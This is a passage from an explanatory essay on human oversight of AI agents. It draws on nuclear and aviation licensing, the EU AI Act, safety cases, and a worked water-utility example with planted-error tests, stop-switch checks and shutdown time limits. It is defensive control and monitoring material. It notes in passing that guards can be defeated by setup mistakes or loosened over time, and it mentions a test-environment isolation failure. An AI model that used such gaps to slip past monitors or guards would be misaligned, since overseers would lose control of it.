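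A company can avoid this dependence by choosing an *open-weight* model, which it can download and run on its own computers. No supplier can then alter or withdraw the copy. But the company has to provide the computing power and expertise, find out about faults and install corrections itself. A small hospital that struggles to test a model from its records supplier would probably struggle even more with these tasks.

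Supplier control also has a large safety advantage because one correction can reach every user at once. When Fable 5 came back, its new classifier protected against the known technique whether or not a customer had heard of it. The corrected Patriot software, by contrast, reached Dhahran a day too late. Epic let customers decide whether to switch to its second sepsis model, and more than 100 organisations kept a version that had done worse at every site in Wong and colleagues' study.

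If Epic had switched every hospital to the new model centrally, many patients would probably have received better predictions. But every site in that study had first adjusted the model to its own records, and the right alert threshold ranged from 14 to 37 across sites. A hospital that received the new model overnight and kept its old threshold might have had far too many alerts or far too few. A central update can correct a fault in the model, but local staff still have to check that it suits their patients.

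A faulty update also reaches every customer at once, whereas a mechanic's mistake usually affects one aircraft. But if customers report their results, the supplier is better placed to notice the fault. Fifty small hospitals that each see 100 sepsis cases a year could together collect 390 cases in about a month, rather than the four years one would need alone. Their combined figures would reveal a fault that affected all of them, but not one confined to a single hospital.

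## Conditions for deploying a system that needs skilled oversight

Most hospitals decide for themselves how thoroughly to test an AI model and who should supervise it. Nuclear plants and airlines have much less choice because their regulators set conditions for both the people and the equipment. A reactor or aircraft that no longer meets those conditions usually has to be shut down or grounded within a set time.

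### Rules for nuclear plants

The NRC licenses every US reactor operator individually, for a particular plant, for six years at a time. A candidate has to pass a written examination and an operating test. Part 55 of the NRC's regulations then requires operators to keep proving their competence:

- They take an operating test every year, and a comprehensive written examination in each training cycle, which can last at most 24 months.
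- They work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in the job every calendar quarter.
- If they fall short of that, they must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before they can resume the job.

A plant with one reactor needs at least four licensed people on shift while the reactor is running, two of them senior operators. If a crew member unexpectedly fails to turn up, the NRC's standard terms give the plant two hours to find a replacement. Someone with a licence must be at the controls at all times, including during those two hours.

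Under a separate regulation, the maintenance rule, plants set performance goals for safety equipment, monitor whether it meets them, and review the results at least every 24 months. Before staff take equipment out of service, they must assess how much the work will raise the risk of an accident.

Each plant's licence also includes *technical specifications*, which list the equipment that must work and how long the reactor may run without it. A typical plant has two emergency diesel generators per reactor. Under the NRC's standard terms, if one fails, staff have 72 hours to repair it. If they don't, they must shut the reactor down within the next six hours. If both fail, they have two hours to restore one. Some plants may take longer to repair a single failed generator.

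These rules set a minimum standard, but as the Halden simulator study showed, a licensed crew may still not recognise a rare failure.

### Rules for airlines

An airline pilot needs a *type rating*, a qualification for one type of aircraft, to fly a jet as captain or co-pilot. The FAA also requires three take-offs and landings in that type within the previous 90 days, which pilots can do in an approved simulator. Under the standard rules, captains take a proficiency check every 12 months, and either another check or a course of simulator training every six months. Co-pilots do both half as often. Many airlines follow an FAA-approved alternative programme.

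The requirement for recent practice covers only part of a pilot's job. Three landings every 90 days give pilots little practice at navigating without the flight computer or diagnosing failed instruments, the tasks that pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had the most trouble with. The FAA has since added some of the missing practice by requiring airline pilots' simulator training, from March 2019, to include flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings and recovering from a full stall, both of which the Air France crew failed to do.

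Pilots also need training when a new version of their aircraft behaves differently. The training works only if the manufacturer and the regulator recognise which differences matter. Pilots who moved from the previous 737 to the MAX took a short computer course that did not mention MCAS.

Each airline has a *minimum equipment list* of items that may be out of order in flight. Mechanics have 3, 10 or 120 days to repair most items, depending on the category, and other items have individual limits. If a broken item that affects airworthiness isn't on the list, the aircraft can't take off with passengers until someone repairs it.

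### The EU AI Act's rules on oversight

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, is the nearest equivalent for AI. It places duties on *providers*, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and on *deployers*, the organisations that use them. In July 2026 the EU amended it through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Three articles deal most directly with overseers:

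| Article | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers support the development of their staff's AI literacy | February 2025, with new wording from July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep logs | December 2027 or August 2028 |

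The Digital Omnibus on AI weakened Article 4 of the EU AI Act. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they only have to take measures that support its development, and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. EU legislators explained that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), organisations will need to document their training but not certify anyone's competence.

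The Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. A private hospital that buys a diagnostic system in early 2028 could therefore use it for years without these duties applying.

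Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a provider must design the system so that overseers can understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. In Skitka's experiments, general warnings about this bias had little effect, which suggests that awareness alone isn't enough to prevent it.

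The European Commission's page *Article 26* gives deployers' duties in full. Deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

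### What the AI Act leaves out

The AI Act requires competent overseers but, unlike the nuclear and aviation rules, doesn't require anyone to test them. It also doesn't specify how much recent practice overseers need or how many must be on duty. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), reports that companies point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart can show who is responsible, but not whether that person catches errors.

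The AI Act also has no explicit duty to stop a system when its overseers are absent or its monitoring has failed. A lawyer could argue that running a high-risk system all night with nobody watching breaches the duty to assign overseers, or creates a risk that requires suspension. But staff on the night shift would have to work that out themselves, whereas a reactor crew can look up how long they may keep operating under such conditions.

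Keeping logs for six months may also not be long enough. Anthropic found the record of its January 2026 incident in August, and a company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the evidence by then. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems did not apply to the test involved.

The AI Act's wording is vague because the Act covers everything from recruitment software to lifts, and no single examination or practice interval would suit them all. Providers can supply the details in their instructions, which Article 13 requires to describe the oversight measures and any maintenance the system needs, including how often. Deployers must follow those instructions. Technical standards, which the EU is still preparing, could also be more specific.

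A provider loses sales if its instructions require three trained overseers and monthly drills while a competitor's require only one person with a stop button. The FAA and the NRC don't leave such conditions entirely to the manufacturer, and the AI Act's requirements may stay weak unless standards or regulators set a minimum.

### Investing in overseers

One response is to improve oversight, and Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting it. An organisation first describes the task, the AI system and its known failures. For each group of overseers, it then records their skills, their authority to stop the system, the tools they rely on and how those tools can fail. It also records how often they monitor the system, what should prompt them to act and how they report a problem.

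A hospital could use this template to discover that its only qualified overseer works during the day, or that nobody has permission to switch the system off. Filling it in takes expertise in the task, the technology and governance, which a small hospital may not have. It also records only what the organisation intends to happen. Gaube and colleagues accept that it is hard to test whether oversight meets legal requirements, and that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI output quickly.

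Overseers also need a job that people can do well for years. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which small groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn the system's weaknesses and concentrate on borderline cases.

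Employers can learn from these workshops what overseers dislike, but the workshops don't show that people catch more errors when they enjoy the work. Concentrating on borderline cases could make oversight worse if the system's most serious mistakes look routine. Faas and colleagues are still right to raise motivation, because most training addresses only what overseers know.

### When oversight gives false reassurance

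In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that many do more harm than good. In his view, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the policies help to legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the official who has the final say. That official is also a convenient scapegoat when something goes wrong.

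Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan.

Weak oversight may be better than none if the organisation would have used the system anyway. Students in Skitka's study, for example, stopped nearly half of their automated aid's errors. But if a hospital would have rejected an AI system without human oversight, adding an overseer who misses half of its errors may expose patients to a risk they would otherwise have avoided.

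Collecting the evidence that Green's proposal requires takes time, and in the meantime an agency might rely on officials who make more mistakes than the algorithm would. Small agencies might never be able to afford the studies. Green's own evidence also comes from government decisions about people, such as who should receive benefits or be released before trial, where the right answer is often disputed. An engineer checking whether a valve should be open has a better chance of recognising a mistake than an official making those decisions.

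Gaube and colleagues cite Green's warning and share it. The two sides disagree about what to do while nobody knows whether oversight works. Those who want to invest in overseers would often use the system and improve its oversight during use, while Green would want evidence that oversight works before using the system. His position is stronger where a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, and where the organisation could test its overseers before deployment.

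### Designs that need less skill

Engineers often prefer designs that depend less on people. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, for example, is designed to cool itself for 72 hours after an accident using gravity and natural circulation, without operator action or mains or diesel power. People still have to refill a water tank eventually, but they have three days to prepare instead of a few minutes.

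An organisation can make an AI agent less dependent on its overseer in three ways. It can limit what the agent can do, for instance by letting it read a database but not delete anything. It can make actions reversible, by holding payments for a day or saving a copy of each file before the agent changes it. Or it can give the agent a safe default, so that the agent stops and waits if it loses contact with its overseer.

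Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe what safety engineers do when they can't fully verify a component. The engineers define a range of conditions in which the system is safe, then add a separate *guard*, a simpler device that they can verify, to keep the system within that range. For example, a nuclear plant's protection system monitors pressure and temperature without modeling everything that happens in the core. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that AI companies' safety frameworks instead rely mostly on adjusting the model itself.

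A guard works equally well at three in the morning and doesn't get bored. But it has drawbacks:

- Someone has to set it up and maintain it, and a mistake can defeat it, as happened with the isolation of Anthropic's test environments.
- It can only enforce limits that someone can specify. A guard can cap a drug dose, but it can't easily tell whether the patient needed a different drug.
- It makes the agent less useful. Staff will want to loosen limits that get in their way, and each change may look harmless, as each longer greasing interval did at Alaska Airlines.
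- Some systems have no safe default. Stopping a ventilator is as dangerous as running it badly.

Limits on the agent shift some of the required skill from the overseer to the people who design and maintain the limits. This is usually an improvement, because those people can work without time pressure and have someone else check the result. The system still needs an overseer who can judge the decisions that the limits allow.

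### Arguing that a deployment is safe

In several industries, an organisation must present a *safety case* to run a dangerous system. This is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as the last of eight steps. Engineers first describe the system's surroundings, including the people who will operate it, and work out what could go wrong. Then they set safety requirements, design the system, and check that it meets them.

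This process is hard to apply to general-purpose AI models. Engineers don't understand a trained model well enough to verify how it will behave in every situation, and its developer doesn't know where customers will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself, because software is only safe or unsafe as part of a larger system. By the same reasoning, a developer's safety case for a model can't cover a hospital with nobody on duty to oversee the model at night, so the hospital needs its own safety case.

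Writing a safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they missed the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft.

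A safety case is most useful if it states in advance what would show that the system is no longer safe. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The pause was costly for the company. But if a company decides for itself when it is confident, outsiders can't tell whether it resumed because the safeguards were adequate or because the pause had become too expensive. A nuclear reactor's technical specifications define which equipment must be working before the crew can restart it, so the crew's own confidence is not enough.

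### A water utility with an AI agent

Suppose a water utility wants an AI agent to adjust its pumps, valves and chlorine dosing. The agent proposes ten changes an hour, day and night, and an overseer approves or refuses each one. If one proposal in 1,000 would do harm, for example by adding too little chlorine, the overseer would face about 88 harmful proposals a year. These figures are invented, but the utility could estimate its own by running the agent for some months without letting it change anything.

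If the overseers miss 5% of the harmful proposals, 4.4 a year get through, compared with 46 if they miss 53%, as Skitka's students did. Suppose the utility adds a separate controller that refuses any change outside fixed limits on pressure and chlorine, and this guard blocks 90% of the harmful changes that people approve. With the weaker overseers, about 4.6 a year would then get through, almost the same as with excellent overseers and no guard. With excellent overseers and the guard, about one would get through every two years. This assumes that the guard catches the errors people miss as reliably as any others.

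The utility should therefore install the guard first. It still needs to know how good its overseers are, because the difference between 46 and 4.4 is large and an organisational chart doesn't show it.

The overseer shouldn't also be running the network, given Parasuraman and colleagues' findings on divided attention. After holidays, illness and training, a full-time employee works perhaps 1,700 hours a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so keeping one overseer on duty around the clock takes at least 5.2 people, or six in practice. If the agent runs only for 12 hours on weekdays, two people are enough. Staffing may therefore determine when a small utility can use the agent.

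**Workload.** If a careful check takes three minutes, ten proposals an hour take up half of the overseer's time. The utility could limit the agent to 15 proposals an hour and make it wait after that. Otherwise, on a busy night, the overseer could end up approving proposals without reading them, as happened with the software company's backlog.

### Measuring the miss fraction with planted errors

The utility can measure how many errors its overseers miss by planting harmful proposals among the real ones and counting how many the overseers approve. Airports already do something similar with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then shows screeners whether they spotted the weapons.

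The number of planted errors depends on what the utility wants to show. If overseers really miss 5% of errors, the chance that they catch *n* independent ones in a row is 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% when *n* reaches 59:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If the overseers catch all 59, the utility can therefore say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of errors like these. If it allows for a miss or two, it needs more:

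| Miss fraction to rule out | No misses allowed | One miss allowed | Two misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The utility has to choose the number of planted errors before the test begins. If it plants 59 but extends the test to 93 whenever the team misses one, a team that misses 5% of errors has about a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

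The shortest test also often fails good teams. Overseers who miss only 2% of errors have a 30% chance of catching all 59. In the longer test, with 124 errors and two misses allowed, their chance of passing rises to 55%. A failed test is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove the team is bad.

A passed test also does not show that every member of the team is competent. With six overseers, each sees about ten planted errors, and someone who catches all ten could still plausibly miss up to 26% of errors in general. To hold each person to the 5% standard, the utility would have to plant 59 errors for each of them, which might take more than a year.

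The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Fifty-nine copies of one obvious mistake would test only whether people notice that mistake. The utility could take examples from its own near misses and ask someone outside the team to invent others. If it relies on an alert tool to highlight risky proposals, the planted errors should pass through that tool too, so that the test includes errors the tool misses. If someone approves a planted change, the guard or another block must stop it from reaching the pumps.

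Over three months, 59 planted errors would make up about one in 370 proposals. The overseers would see 81 harmful proposals instead of 22. People tend to be more careful when they see an aid fail more often, so the result will overstate how well the overseers would do without planted errors. The best solution is to keep planting them, which also gives overseers practice and feedback. This becomes more valuable as the agent improves and real errors become rare, but it is unknown whether it would preserve the overseers' skill for years.

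Planting errors in proposals can test overseers, but managers could easily ruin the test by punishing people who miss the errors. Overseers may then start looking for signs that a proposal is fake instead of judging whether it is safe.

### Practice without the agent

When the agent is off, the staff have to run the network by hand. The utility could give each of its six overseers one 12-hour shift a month without the agent, for a total of 72 shifts a year, or about 10% of the agent's possible running time. The evidence on refresher training supports intervals of months rather than years, though it concerns other kinds of skill.

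Planned shifts don't test what happens when the agent fails unexpectedly, so the utility also needs unannounced drills. Before each one, it should write down what counts as success, such as keeping pressure and chlorine within limits throughout and taking full manual control within 30 minutes. The first drills could take place at quiet times, with the guard still active.

Some drills should last longer than one shift. Customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. In an outage that long, a utility with only one expert who can run the network by hand would struggle by the second night. A three-day drill would show whether every crew can run it by hand.

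### Testing the stop mechanism

The off switch for the agent is an idle safeguard, so the formula for hidden failures applies. If it fails about once every 48 months and the utility wants it to be out of order no more than 1% of the time, the interval between tests should be at most:

2 × 0.01 × 48 months ≈ 1 month

The utility won't know the real failure rate at first. Twelve successful monthly tests would show only that the chance of failure at each test is probably below 22%. The utility should therefore also test the switch after every software update, when a new fault is most likely.

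A proper test of the stop command checks its effect at the pumps. Otherwise, a screen might show that the agent has stopped while commands it sent earlier are still waiting to run. The valve indicator at Three Mile Island misled operators in a similar way.

### When to switch the agent off

The utility can set time limits like those in a reactor's technical specifications:

| Condition | Time allowed | What happens next |
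|---|---|---|
| No qualified overseer at the desk | None | The agent makes no changes |
| Alert tool or logging out of order | 1 hour | The agent makes no changes |
| Stop mechanism fails a test | None | Staff disconnect the agent until they have repaired and retested it |
| Supplier changes the model | None | The agent can propose changes but not make them until the utility has repeated its tests |
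| Too many planted errors missed | 1 day | The agent can make only small, reversible changes |
| An overseer fails a drill or misses a month of practice | None | That person works under supervision until they pass |

These limits are shorter than the 72 hours a reactor crew has to repair a diesel generator. The plant needs the generator only if it loses outside power, which is unlikely in any given three days. The utility's overseer and alert tool, however, have to deal with every proposal. At ten proposals an hour, the agent makes an average of 0.01 harmful ones in one hour and 0.72 in 72 hours. A time limit should therefore depend on how often the safeguard has to act, so organisations can't simply copy one from another industry.

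When the agent stops, the pumps should stay at their last approved settings until a person takes over. Any overseer should be able to stop the agent without asking a manager. Extending a time limit should require written approval from someone outside the operations department, because operations managers are under the most pressure to keep the agent running.

All this would cost a small utility far more than the agent's subscription. The utility could instead use the agent only to write recommendations for the day shift, with no connection to the pumps. It would lose much of the benefit, and staff might still follow bad advice, but a person would have to carry out any change to the network.
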